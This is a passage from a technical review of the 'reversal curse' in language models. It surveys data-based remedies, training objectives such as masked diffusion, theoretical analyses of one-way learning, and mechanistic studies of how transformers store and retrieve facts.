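The remedy tested by Lampinen and colleagues changes only the training text. When they added inferences written by a language model, their fine-tuned model did almost as well as one that had the facts in its prompt. The added text included both rephrasings and reversals, but the rephrasings alone are unlikely to explain the gain, since Berglund and colleagues had found that rephrasings did not help models answer reverse questions.

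The language model wrote these inferences either from one sentence at a time or from a single document given together with the rest of the training set. The second method can connect facts from different documents, but the model has to process the whole training set again for each document. That is practical for a few thousand short documents but would take a great deal of compute for a pretraining corpus. *Latent learning* points out that someone also has to decide before training which kinds of inference to write out. Reversals won't help with a question that needs some other inference.

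The same study suggests that counting statements may overestimate how much a model learns from them. Adding inferences to the documents about the invented hierarchy worked better when the researchers split the documents into separate sentences for training. They suspect that when a document states a fact twice, the first statement makes the second easy to predict, so the model learns less from it.

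This could matter for ordinary text, which often states a fact in both orders close together. In an example from Berglund and colleagues, a passage introduces Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman in space, then begins the next sentence with "As the first woman in space" and repeats her name. When predicting her name the second time, the model can copy it from the previous sentence instead of recalling it.

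### Would more examples of the rule help?

All these remedies supply the missing order for the same facts the researchers then test. Learning the general rule that a relation implies its converse would be far more useful, because the model would then need no reversed text about new facts. Ordinary text already contains many facts in both orders, and adding more has repeatedly failed to help. Berglund and colleagues added descriptions of some celebrities in both orders, and Allen-Zhu and Li added practice questions about 50,000 people, but neither addition improved recall for anyone else.

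The Meta team paired 10,000 artificial names with 10,000 others and trained a small transformer on sentences such as "a has a feature b". For half of the pairs, the training data also included the reversed sentence, "b is a feature of a". After 500 passes through the data, the model's accuracy on the reversed sentences for the other half was 0%, although it had seen 5,000 examples of how to reverse a sentence and almost nothing else.

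They also took the model that had trained on a trillion tokens in both directions and fine-tuned it on new celebrities without reversing the new text. Its reversal accuracy was 0% for names and 0.3% for descriptions, so extensive training on reversed text had not taught it to reverse new facts.

However, more examples can teach a model to complete the converse of a fact stated in its prompt. Zhu and colleagues tested models on prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of", using names that had never appeared in training. GPT-2 succeeded 6% of the time at first, 38% after further training on 30,000 invented families and 99% after 50,000. Variety also helped small models trained from scratch on 10,000 families, whose accuracy was 14% with one version of the text about each family and 95% with ten.

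A model can therefore lack the rule that connects "father" and "son", and it will learn that rule given enough data. But knowing the rule did not enable these models to recall a name in reverse. Zhu and colleagues found that the models did about as badly with symmetric relations such as "friend", where there is no second relation word to learn.

Demonstrating the rule in the prompt does not help much either. Guo and colleagues gave their models five worked examples of the form "C's father is D. D is C's child." before asking for B's child. Accuracy for the copy trained on "A's father is B" went from 6.2% to 5.8%. The examples showed the model how to use the fact that A's father is B, but it still had to retrieve that fact starting from B.

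*Latent learning* describes this weakness, in which training on one use of a fact does not prepare a model for another. But the identity-bridge data recipe, which produced the 50% success rate, does appear to improve reversal without stating any reversed facts. It adds statements that a thing is itself.

### What frequency leaves unexplained

How often text states a fact in each order can explain much of what a model gets right, and perhaps part of the advantage that Calderon and colleagues found for popular facts. The remedies show that training on text in the missing order is usually enough for a model to answer the reverse question. The failed attempts to teach the general rule suggest that models seldom learn to answer it from ordinary training without such text.

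How often each order appears in text does not explain why the model needs to see both. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 a hundred paraphrases of each fact, and the ones in the forward order did not help it answer the reverse question. A person who had read a hundred sentences about the director of "A Journey Through Time" would not also need sentences that began with the film.

The text also can't be the whole cause if another kind of model can learn both directions from it. Zhu and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which learns by restoring hidden words, on their text about invented families. It answered forward and reverse questions about equally well, even though the text stated the relationships in only one order. They consider this result qualitative because their diffusion training was not fully developed. Still, the frequency of each order was the same for both kinds of model,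 and only the one trained by next-token prediction showed a large gap between forward and reverse questions.

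## Is it because models are trained to predict the next token?

Two models can be trained on the same sentence but practise different predictions. A model trained by next-token prediction on "femp are more dangerous than glon" gets no practice at predicting "femp" from "glon". If this causes the reversal curse, a training method that provides that practice should remove the curse without any change to the text, and taking the practice away should bring the curse back.

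### One probability, two products

Write s for the source, r for the relation and t for the target. The rules of probability allow two ways of splitting up the probability of a sentence that states them in this order:

P(s, r, t) = P(s) × P(r | s) × P(t | s, r)

P(s, r, t) = P(t) × P(r | t) × P(s | r, t)

The first line calculates the sentence's probability from left to right and the second from right to left, so both must give the same number. Suppose a text consists of 100 equally common sentences, all with the same relation, and each name appears in only one sentence. Both products are then 1/100 × 1 × 1, because the source determines everything after it and the target determines everything before it.

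Next-token prediction trains a model on the three factors in the first line. Answering a reverse question depends on the last factor in the second line, P(s | r, t), which the model is never trained to predict.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider problem. The tokens in a text of n tokens can be predicted in n! different orders, and next-token training uses only one of them. A model has the factorization curse if the probability it gives a text changes when it predicts the tokens in a different order. On this view, whether a model learns the converse depends more on which tokens it has been trained to predict from which others than on logic.

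### One step of training

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, describe a model that can be worked through by hand. (This group is different from the Zhu and colleagues who trained models on invented families.) The model ignores the relation and stores a table of scores, with a row for each input token and a column for each token it can predict. To turn a row into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results.

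Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, femp, glon, zax and trillip, and all its scores start at zero. It then gives each token a probability of 25%, whatever token came before. When the model is trained on "femp glon", the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39. The gradient for each score in the femp row is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct, which gives −0.75 for glon and 0.25 for the other three. With a step size of 1, gradient descent subtracts these numbers from the scores.

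| Token read | Score of femp | Score of glon | Score of zax | Score of trillip | Probability of the other name in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| femp | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | rises from 25% to 48% |
| glon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | stays at 25% |

A second step raises the probability of "glon" after "femp" to 65%, and further steps bring it close to 100%. The glon row never changes, however often the sentence is repeated, because its scores play no part in the loss and their gradient is therefore exactly zero. This would explain why a hundred paraphrases in the same order didn't help GPT-3 learn the converse.

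A real model has no separate row for each token, so training on one pair of names can affect others. In a more realistic version, each token has a fixed vector of d random numbers, and the score for predicting y after x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a matrix of weights. A training step on "femp glon" adds roughly a multiple of xyᵀ to Θ. If the vectors have length 1, the forward score rises by that multiple, and the reverse score rises by the same multiple times (x·y)², which averages 1/d for random vectors. With 1,000 numbers in each vector, the reverse score therefore rises about a thousandth as much as the forward score.

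### What the proofs cover

Zhu, Huang and colleagues proved that this small benefit never adds up to much in the version with random vectors. Their training data contained every pair in both orders except one, which appeared only forwards. The theorem compares the loss on the missing reverse sentence with the loss on the training data:

(reverse loss now ÷ reverse loss at the start) ≥ (training loss now ÷ training loss at the start)^ε

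ε can be made arbitrarily small by using long enough vectors. With ε = 0.01, training that cuts the loss to a thousandth of its starting value leaves the reverse loss at 93% or more of its starting value. The result also holds for a pretrained model, as long as it starts out near chance on the new pairs.

A second proof covers a one-layer transformer. Every training sentence has three tokens: an entity, a relation symbol and another entity. Some pairs of entities appear in both orders and others in only one. The weights start at zero, and the model trains on one sentence at a time. As training continues, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer to a forward question approaches 1. For pairs that appear in only one order, the probability it assigns to the correct answer to the reverse question never rises above chance.

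This proof relies on a heavily simplified transformer whose prediction depends only on the first entity, not on the relation symbol. Such a model could not apply a rule about converses even if the training data made the rule obvious. The proof also doesn't cover networks with more layers or names made of several tokens.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues therefore trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in only one. In ten runs, it learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but the correct answers to reverse questions became no more probable, and sometimes less. Its internal scores for the untrained direction stayed close to zero, like the glon row in the table. 140 pairs is a small number to learn a rule from, but the Meta team's transformer had also failed after 5,000. Some next-token transformers learn to reverse facts under other conditions, so these results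 describe what standard training tends to produce rather than a limit on what the network can do.

The same mathematics applies to chains of facts. A one-layer transformer that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate sentences does not learn to go directly from A to C, because no training sentence makes it predict C after reading A. It can reach C by writing out B first. The converse may therefore be one of several inferences that models do not learn to make from next-token training.

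Training could use a loss that strengthens both directions at once, but Zhu, Huang and colleagues point out that a model trained this way on "John is tall" might also learn to write "tall is John".

### Same text, different predictions

Kitouni and colleagues compared next-token prediction with two kinds of masked training on the same data. One kind hides a fixed share of the tokens in every text, as BERT's training does. The other hides a share picked at random each time, anywhere from none of the text to all of it.

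The difference matters because names often take several tokens. If training hides each token with a probability of 15%, it hides the whole of a four-token name about once in 2,000 times. Usually part of the name stays visible and the model can guess the rest from it, so the model gets almost no practice at producing the whole name from the rest of the sentence. If the probability is instead picked at random between 0 and 100% each time, training hides the whole name a fifth of the time.

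The table shows accuracy on made-up pairs of token sequences and on facts from Wikipedia articles. The Wikipedia results come from models with 100 million weights.

| Training | Made-up pairs, forward | Made-up pairs, reverse | Wikipedia, forward | Wikipedia, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 100% | 0% | 14% | 4.3% |
| Masked, fixed share | 21% | 22% | 3.4% | 2.7% |
| Masked, random share | 100% | 100% | 11% | 7.9% |

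Masked training with a random share of tokens hidden solved the artificial task completely. On Wikipedia articles, it nearly doubled reverse accuracy and lowered forward accuracy somewhat, but all the scores were low. Mistral 7B, a much larger next-token model fine-tuned on the same articles, reached 21% on forward questions and 5.2% on reverse ones. Its reverse accuracy was about the same at the start of fine-tuning, so it learned almost nothing from the articles in that direction.

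Kitouni and colleagues also tried one of the hardest tasks from Allen-Zhu and Li's study, naming an invented person from a birth date alone. Models trained to predict the next token scored 0%, even when the training data included every text reversed token by token. Models trained with a random share of the tokens masked scored 68%. Their reverse accuracy kept improving long after forward accuracy had reached 100%, which suggests this method needs far more training to learn a fact in reverse. Predicting a word from any part of a text is harder than predicting the next one.

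A model could do well on reverse questions by wrongly treating every relation as symmetric. To check for this, the researchers built chains of three entities in which the middle one had a different neighbor on each side. A model that ignored direction could not reliably pick the correct neighbor. The model trained with a random share answered every question correctly in both directions.

The main comparisons used a different network design for each method, which could have affected the results. But Kitouni and colleagues also ran all the methods on a single design and report consistent findings, so the training objective is the more likely cause.

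### Taking away the prediction of the source

Coda-Forno and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by controlling which words a model had to predict. They compared next-token prediction with two kinds of masked training. In the first, as in BERT, the model fills a gap using the text on both sides. The second keeps next-token prediction but puts an incomplete copy of each sentence before the complete one, as in "___ are more dangerous than glon. Femp are more dangerous than glon." Only the complete copy counts towards the loss. When the model has to predict "femp" in the complete copy, "glon" has already appeared in the incomplete one.

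| Facts | Next-token prediction | Masked, text on both sides visible | Next-token with an incomplete copy first | Masked, but never the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random symbols | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense comparisons | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

All these figures are for reverse questions. In each case, the training data also contained many other facts in both orders.

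The middle columns do not show which kind of masked training is better, because the models differ too. For the comparisons and celebrities, the first kind was tested on BERT-Large, which has 340 million weights, and the second on Gemma-3 4B, which is more than ten times larger and was designed and pretrained differently. Even the next-token results come from a different version of Gemma, one without the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. The experiment with random symbols is a fairer comparison because the researchers trained similar small transformers from scratch.

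The last column is stronger evidence because Coda-Forno and colleagues kept the text, the model and the masking the same, except that they stopped masking the source. The source and target still appeared together in every sentence, and the model was still trained to restore the other words, but its reversal accuracy fell to zero. Masked training therefore seems to enable reversal only if the model is trained to predict the source from the target.

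With the random symbols, the model that saw both sides succeeded consistently only when training hid the target as well as the source.

In another test, the researchers trained a masked model on forward sentences without ever hiding the target, then asked it a question in the same direction. The model scored 0%, even though it had seen the target throughout training and used it to restore other words. Seeing a word in a particular context is apparently not enough to learn to produce it there.

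Coda-Forno and colleagues note that this could affect chatbots. In the later stages of training, developers often calculate the loss only on the answer, not on the user's question. A model may then learn to respond to what the questions contain without learning to produce it.

Masked training could also have taught the models only that "femp" and "glon" go together. The researchers tested this with the false beginning "glon are more dangerous than". Models that had learned only an association should have answered "femp", but they never did. By contrast, a BERT that Kassner and colleagues trained on bare artificial facts often accepted such swaps.

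### Masked diffusion models

BERT can fill small gaps but was not designed to write whole texts. A masked diffusion model turns gap-filling into a way of writing. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, built the best-known one, LLaDA, with 8 billion weights and 2.3 trillion tokens of training text. For each training text, they picked a number p between 0 and 1 at random and hid each token with probability p. The model then predicted all the hidden tokens at once from the visible ones. The loss is the average of

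(1/p) × the sum of −log P(hidden token | visible tokens)

over all the hidden tokens. Dividing by p makes up for the smaller number of predictions when little of the text is hidden. This is essentially the random-share masking that Kitouni and colleagues tested.

To answer a question, LLaDA starts with a row of hidden tokens after the question and predicts them all. It keeps the predictions with the highest probability, hides the rest again, and repeats until nothing is hidden. It can therefore write the end of an answer before the beginning.

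Nie and colleagues tested it on 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems, without any further training.

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA's two scores are close together, as the explanation predicts, but mainly because LLaDA was much worse at giving the next line. It beat Qwen at giving the previous line by 4.4 points, or about 22 poems. The models' training texts also differed, so these poems may have appeared more often in some than in others.

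*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* makes a better-controlled comparison of five models, all trained on the same facts in the forward order only. One set of facts linked children to their parents. The other, T-REx, covered a wider range of relations.

| Model | Type | T-REx, forward | T-REx, reverse | Child from parent, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
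| LLaDA 8B | masked diffusion | 92.3% | 81.5% | 43.7% |
| Dream 7B | masked diffusion | 83.0% | 35.0% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | next-token | 87.3% | 2.8% | 6.9% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | next-token | 89.8% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen-3.5 4B | next-token | 100% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

All five models had learned the T-REx facts in the forward direction, but only the diffusion models could recall many of them in reverse. Dream did worse than LLaDA on T-REx. It was first trained to predict the next token and only later switched to masked training, so some effects of the earlier training may remain. Qwen-3.5, the most recent of the next-token models, did no better than the others.

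In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that diffusion models still suffer from the reversal curse. They trained LLaDA on sentences such as "A's parent is B", then on questions and answers about the same facts. It could name A's parent 92% of the time, but B's child only 47% of the time. The 47% is far below 92%, but it is close to the 43.7% in the table and well above the 1–7% that next-token models achieved.

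Part of that drop is also unrelated to direction. When He, Wei and colleagues asked "Whose child is A?", a forward question in different words, accuracy fell to 24%. Some errors were garbled names, such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" for Charles Schermerhorn, which can happen when a model fills in the pieces of a name separately.

Their results for companies and chief executives are harder to explain. After training to name a company's chief executive, LLaDA did so 84% of the time, and 78% of the time when the question was reworded. It answered the reverse question correctly less than 1% of the time in either wording. He, Wei and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in the data. The last stage of training may also have contributed, since it hid only the answers, so the model was trained to predict the executive from the company and never the company from the executive. Nie and colleagues used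 the same kind of training to turn LLaDA into a chatbot. Repeating the experiment with the company names hidden some of the time would show whether this matters.

The paper's remedy, also called DiffER, hides each name as a whole and adds some reversed facts, but it raised accuracy on "Who is B's child?" only from 46.7% to 49.8%.

Masked diffusion has not replaced next-token prediction. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes LLaDA as an initial attempt that still performed worse than strong next-token models, and presents a successor that scores better on average than earlier models of its type.

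### From one gap to another

Masked training on "femp are more dangerous than glon" sometimes hides the first word, so the model has to complete "___ are more dangerous than glon". The gap is to the left of "glon", whereas in a reverse question such as "Glon are less dangerous than ___" it is to the right. Practice with the first does prepare a model for the second, but it isn't obvious why, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* argues that the training objective alone can't explain it.

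The proposed explanation separates what a transformer has learned about two words from how it finds them in a sentence. In a one-layer model, the word B at position j adds the following amount to the score of A at the gap in position i:

α(i, j) × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) measures how strongly B predicts A, much like an entry in the table of scores for femp and glon. α(i, j) is the share of attention from the masked position to position j. Masked training with B visible and A hidden always raises Y(A, B). In the toy model, one such step would change the glon row and raise the probability of "femp" after "glon" from 25% to 48%. Next-token training on the same pair raises only Y(B, A).

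In most current models, a word's position affects how much attention it gets but not the information it contributes. So Y(A, B) is the same on either side of the gap, and the model can use it to answer a reverse question as long as enough attention still reaches B. Enough does seem to reach B, because attention to B in the two arrangements was positively correlated in both the small model and LLaDA.

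The way a model represents position should therefore affect how well it reverses facts. The researchers tested this with one-layer models and sequences of ten tokens, changing only how position was represented. Reversal accuracy was 11.5% when position altered the information itself, and 43.1% with the usual method, which changes attention according to the distance and side of the other word. It was 99.8% with a method that adds an amount for distance to the attention score. A one-layer next-token model scored 0%.

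The mathematical guarantees hold only for models with one layer. For the most common way of representing position, they also depend on a statistical assumption that nobody has shown to hold in real models. The theory also doesn't explain how a model learns that "less" is the converse of "more". The small experiments contained no relation words, and the same mechanism could lead a model to reverse a statement that isn't true in reverse.

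### Is next-token prediction blind to direction?

*Reversal Invariance* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025) seems to contradict all this. It claims that next-token training doesn't favor either direction, because the loss on a whole collection of text is the same as the loss on that text written backwards. The claim requires that reversing the text doesn't change how it divides into tokens, and that the model can adjust how it handles positions. The paper contains no experiments.

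The two claims are compatible because the training method favours neither direction, but each model learns only the direction it is trained on. Sahasrabudhe compares two training runs, one on normal text and one on reversed text, while the reversal curse concerns a single model after a single run. A model trained only on reversed text would be trained to predict "femp" from "glon" and never "glon" from "femp", so it would have the same weakness in the opposite direction.

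The proof also does not establish the full claim. It reverses both the text and the direction in which the network reads, so the network makes exactly the same predictions as before. In ordinary training on reversed text, the model instead has to predict each word from the words that follow it in the original text. A perfect model would have the same total loss either way, since the two products at the start of this discussion are equal, but a real model's losses may differ.

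In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) trained pairs of identical models on the same text, one to predict the next token and the other the previous one. The final losses for models with 405 million weights, trained on about 27 billion tokens, were as follows.

| Language | Predicting the next token | Predicting the previous token | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
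| English | 2.880 | 2.902 | 0.76% |
| French | 2.788 | 2.862 | 2.65% |

The backward models did slightly worse in all eight languages tested. The gap grew with longer context windows and was much smaller in very small models. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that some patterns are easier to compute in one direction. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from their product is hard, even though the product contains all the information needed.

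This asymmetry is tiny compared with the reversal curse, in which a model can recall a fact almost perfectly in one direction and not at all in the other. The models trained to predict earlier words from later ones did almost as well as the forward models, so text is not much harder to predict backwards. GPT-4 more likely has difficulty with the line before a given one because it wasn't trained to predict in that direction.

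A second paper by the same author, *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers* (Sahasrabudhe, 2025), found a larger gap in an artificial task. Sahasrabudhe paired random strings of eight letters and digits and trained separate models to predict each string from its partner. In some versions, several sources shared one target, so even a perfect model would have to guess the source. He therefore subtracted the lowest loss that a perfect model could reach. The table shows the remaining loss.

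| Sources per target | Transformer, target from source | Transformer, source from target | Simpler network, target from source | Simpler network, source from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 2.07 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 1.57 | 0.42 | 0.53 |

The simpler network reads the whole string at once and predicts all the characters of the answer together. With five sources per target, its gap was 0.22, and the transformer's was 1.16. Sahasrabudhe attributes the difference to the transformer's design and training. However, a GPT-2 with ordinary pretraining had a gap of only 0.06 on the same task, and with eight sources per target it did slightly better in the reverse direction.

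The two directions differed in how often each answer appeared in training, as well as in order. With five sources per target, each target was the answer in five training pairs and each source in only one, which makes the targets easier to memorise. Where the transformer showed no gap, its loss was high in both directions, so it had not learned either task well.

Whatever causes this gap, it arises when models are trained in both directions and one is harder to learn. In the reversal curse experiments, the models weren't trained in the reverse direction. They also failed on facts with exactly one source for each target, where this test found no gap.

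## Is it because of where the network stores and reads facts?

Next-token training improves the prediction of the target from the source and leaves the reverse prediction almost unchanged. But a network uses the same weights for all its predictions, so it isn't obvious why the improvement stays in one direction. The third explanation is that a transformer stores a fact in a way that lets it retrieve the fact only from the source. Weights in the earlier layers respond to the source's name, and later layers turn the result into the target. A question that gives only the target would not activate those earlier weights.

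### From a name to an answer

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-weight model, that matter most when it recalls a fact. They ran each of 1,000 prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", three times. In the first run, the model worked normally. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal representation to its value from the first run. If the answer became more probable again, that representation carried information needed for the answer.

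As expected, restoring the last position in the late layers helped, because the answer comes from that position. Restoring the last token of the source's name in the middle layers also helped, recovering 8.7 points at layer 15. At that token, feed-forward layers had a larger peak effect (6.6 points) than attention (1.6 points). Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward layers store facts about an entity and supply them once the model has read the entity's name.

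Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, then traced how this information becomes an answer. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and disabled parts of the network to see what changed. Recall took three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the source. The representation at the end of "Beats Music" gathers many things the model associates with the company, before the model has read what the sentence will say about it. For "Iron Man", the words closest to this representation included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Disabling ten early feed-forward layers in a row cut the share of related words by about 88%.
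2. Attention carries the relation, here "is owned by", to the last position.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers extract the target from the enriched source. Blocking attention from the last position to the source's name at this stage cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%.

In the third step, attention does select the answer, moving it to first place from an average rank of about 1,000th among the words closest to the enriched source.

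Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found in *Summing Up the Facts* that the model selects a fact by adding up several partial signals. In Pythia-2.8B, some attention heads raise the probability of facts about the source whichever relation the prompt contains, so "basketball" becomes more likely even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads raise the probability of countries in general, whoever the prompt mentions. The correct country comes out highest because both kinds of head raise its probability.

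How much attention and feed-forward layers each contribute to recalling a fact also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen models, early attention layers contribute more than feed-forward layers at the end of the source's name. Recall still runs from the name in the prompt to facts about the source.

### Why the lookup runs one way

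Meng and colleagues treat a feed-forward layer as a memory that holds keys and values in a single matrix W. Suppose it stores only the fact that femp are more dangerous than glon. Let k be the key the layer receives when the model reads "femp", and v the value that raises the probability of "glon". Then

W = v kᵀ

If k has length 1, reading "femp" gives Wk = v, and the model can answer "glon". Reading "glon" produces a different key, k′, and the output is v multiplied by the overlap between k and k′. This is close to zero if the two keys are unrelated. If they overlap, the output still favors "glon", which is the wrong answer.

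The matrix does contain enough information to go back, because Wᵀv gives a multiple of k. But a transformer has no step that multiplies by the transposed matrix. To answer the reverse question, it needs a second entry, with a key for reading "glon" and a value v′ for writing "femp":

W = v kᵀ + v′ k′ᵀ

Meng and colleagues ran into this when they edited such memories by hand, since changing a fact in both directions took two edits.

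The same reasoning applies to GPT-3 and Daphne Barrington. Training on sentences that start with her name adds the film to the facts the model gathers when it reads "Daphne Barrington", but doesn't add her to the facts it gathers when it reads "A Journey Through Time". Heads that favor directors or names in general can still respond to the question, so the model may answer with the wrong person's name. A multiple-choice question avoids the problem because each listed name supplies a key the model can use.

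The relation itself may be intact even when reversal fails. Zhu and colleagues found stable signals of the relation between "father" and "son" in the middle layers of small models that had learned it. In unsuccessful models, the signals appeared late and weakened at the final layer.

None of these studies traced what happens inside the network when a model fails to answer a reverse question. Geva and colleagues, for example, used only prompts that the models answered correctly. The studies therefore show how a one-way failure could arise, but not that a transformer has to store facts this way.

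### One symbol for each entity

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, found conditions under which ordinary transformers do learn to reverse facts. They replaced names with symbols, so that each entity had its own single vector, and used six pairs of converse relations. The training data gave every fact about one group of entities in both directions, but each fact about another group in only one direction, chosen at random. They then tested the models on the other direction.

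They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank. For each question, the model ranks all the possible answers, and the reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the right one. First place scores 1, second place 0.5 and tenth place 0.1. The final score is the average over all questions. Guessing among thousands of candidates would score close to 0.

| Layers | 2,500 entities with facts in both directions | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
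|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.947 | 0.964 |
| 6 | 0.890 | 0.858 | 0.951 | 0.861 |
| 12 | 0.810 | 0.878 | 0.951 | 0.960 |
| 18 | 0.823 | 0.850 | 0.944 | 0.975 |

Even the lowest score, 0.81, means the right answer came first for at least 62% of the questions. The scores are slightly inflated because Wang and Sun reported each model's best result on the test questions over three million training steps.

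This result limits what the training method can explain. The models were never trained to predict the source from the target for the test facts, but they usually ranked the source first or close to it.

However, a single symbol per entity may not be enough. Coda-Forno and colleagues also used one in their simplest test, and their next-token model scored near zero. They had only 1,000 entities and surrounded many of the facts with random symbols, and either difference might matter. Nobody has yet reconciled the two results.

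Wang and Sun then gave the entities names made of two tokens, like a first name and a surname. Ten entities shared each token. The same kind of transformer scored 0.0% on the reversed facts, whatever its depth, with 50,000 entities in the first group. The facts and relations had not changed, so the names must have caused the failure.

### Reading a name and writing it

One of the two causes Wang and Sun propose is that the model represents an entity differently when it reads the name and when it writes it. When each entity is a single symbol, the model uses the same vector for both, because it scores possible answers with the vectors it reads. When a name has two tokens, the lower layers combine them into a representation of the entity, while the upper layers only have to produce the first token and then the next. Nothing in training makes these two representations match, so what the model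 learns about an entity as a source can stay separate from what it learns about it as a target.

They relate this to the binding problem in cognitive science, the problem of explaining how a brain combines scattered information about one thing. For example, a person who reads about the host city of the 2024 Summer Olympics, and separately about the center of the French Revolution, connects both to Paris.

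The other proposed cause is that learning about one entity alters the representation of another. Training can adjust a symbol's vector directly, but it can adjust a name's representation only by changing weights that other names also use.

A small example shows the leak. Suppose "Anna Reed" activates units 1 and 2 of a feed-forward layer, and "Anna Cole" activates units 2 and 3. Each unit adds its own output vector, and the sum represents the person. In one training step, the loss would fall if Reed's representation moved in the direction (1, 0) and Cole's in the direction (0, 1). With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent makes these changes:

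| Unit | Active for | Change to its output vector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reed | (0.1, 0) |
| 2 | Reed and Cole | (0.1, 0.1) |
| 3 | Cole | (0, 0.1) |

Reed's representation is the sum of units 1 and 2, so it moves by (0.2, 0.1). It goes half as far in Cole's direction as in its own. Wang and Sun give the general rule:

change in Reed = step size × [(α·α) × Reed's direction + (α·β) × Cole's direction]

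α and β list how strongly each name activates the units. In the example, α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), so α·α is 2 and α·β is 1. If the names shared no units, α·β would be zero and nothing would leak. Sharing units can save space and does no harm when the model only reads the names, but it causes a problem during learning. That problem should grow as the distortions build up over many layers.

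### A model built to test both causes

To test the first cause, Wang and Sun built a model that predicts a representation instead of a token. One part of the network turns each name into a vector. A second part predicts the target's vector from the source and the relation. Training pushes this prediction to be closer to the vector the first part computes for the correct name than to those for other entities in the same batch. The model therefore has to output the representation it would form by reading the name. The design is a version of the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed for other reasons.

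This model learned to reverse many of the facts, although it still predicted only from left to right. Its performance fell as the network got deeper and as more entities shared each token of a name, a pattern that leaking updates would produce. When 20 entities shared each token, some of the deeper versions scored close to zero.

To reduce the leaks, Wang and Sun replaced the last feed-forward layer of the name-reading part with a memory layer, which has very many units but activates only a few at a time. In effect, this gives each distinct name its own vector again. The change improved reversal considerably. Widening the ordinary layers helped only a little, even when the name-reading part had almost as many weights as it did with the memory layer (61.1 million against 61.4 million), so extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement.

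Adding memory layers to a standard next-token transformer did not help. Preventing leaks helped only once the model read and wrote each entity in the same way, which suggests that the mismatch between reading and writing is the larger obstacle.

The redesigned model depends on several assumptions that its builders put in by hand:

- The network has to know where in the text each entity's representation forms.
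- It matches representations only between an entity in a question and an entity in an answer.
- The memory layer assumes that each name belongs to a different entity, so it would hinder learning about someone with two names.

The test also scored the predicted vector against the vectors of all known entities, so the model never had to write a name. In these ways, the redesign manually restored what the symbols had provided. Its results support both proposed causes in the case of artificial two-token names, but Wang and Sun did not measure either cause inside a large language model, and they call both conjectures.

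They also showed that reversal is useful for more than answering simple questions. A model that has learned "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z" can add the numbers to get 8, but must then work back from 8 to Z before it can use Z in another sum. On puzzles with up to about 6,500 such facts, the redesigned model, with the facts stored in its weights, beat the reasoning models o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were given the facts in the prompt.

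### A bridge made of statements that say nothing

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* keeps the ordinary transformer and next-token prediction, and changes only the data. It fine-tunes Llama-3.2-1B on 100 invented married couples, using three kinds of question for each couple.

| Training question | Answer | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| The name of Alice's husband is? | Bob | 6 |
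| The wife of Alice's husband is? | Alice | 1 |
| The name of Bob is? | Bob | 1 |

Only the question in the first row gives information about the marriage, because the other two are true of any couple. The model then had to answer "The wife of Bob is?", which it had never seen. It got about half of these questions right, and did about as well with parents and children. A copy trained only on the forward fact got none right.

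When the researchers replaced the second question with the simpler "The name of Alice is?", the model never learned to reverse the facts and often answered that the wife of Bob is Bob. Even with the successful wording, it at first repeated the name in almost every answer, and took about 200 training steps to reduce this to about 10%.

The successful wording trains the model on something close to the reverse question. To answer "The wife of Alice's husband is?", it has to predict Alice. If it has already inferred that Alice's husband is Bob, it is in effect predicting Alice from Bob. The result is therefore compatible with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that a model must learn to predict the source. But the source's name is also in the question, so the model can copy it, which may explain why the recipe works only half the time.

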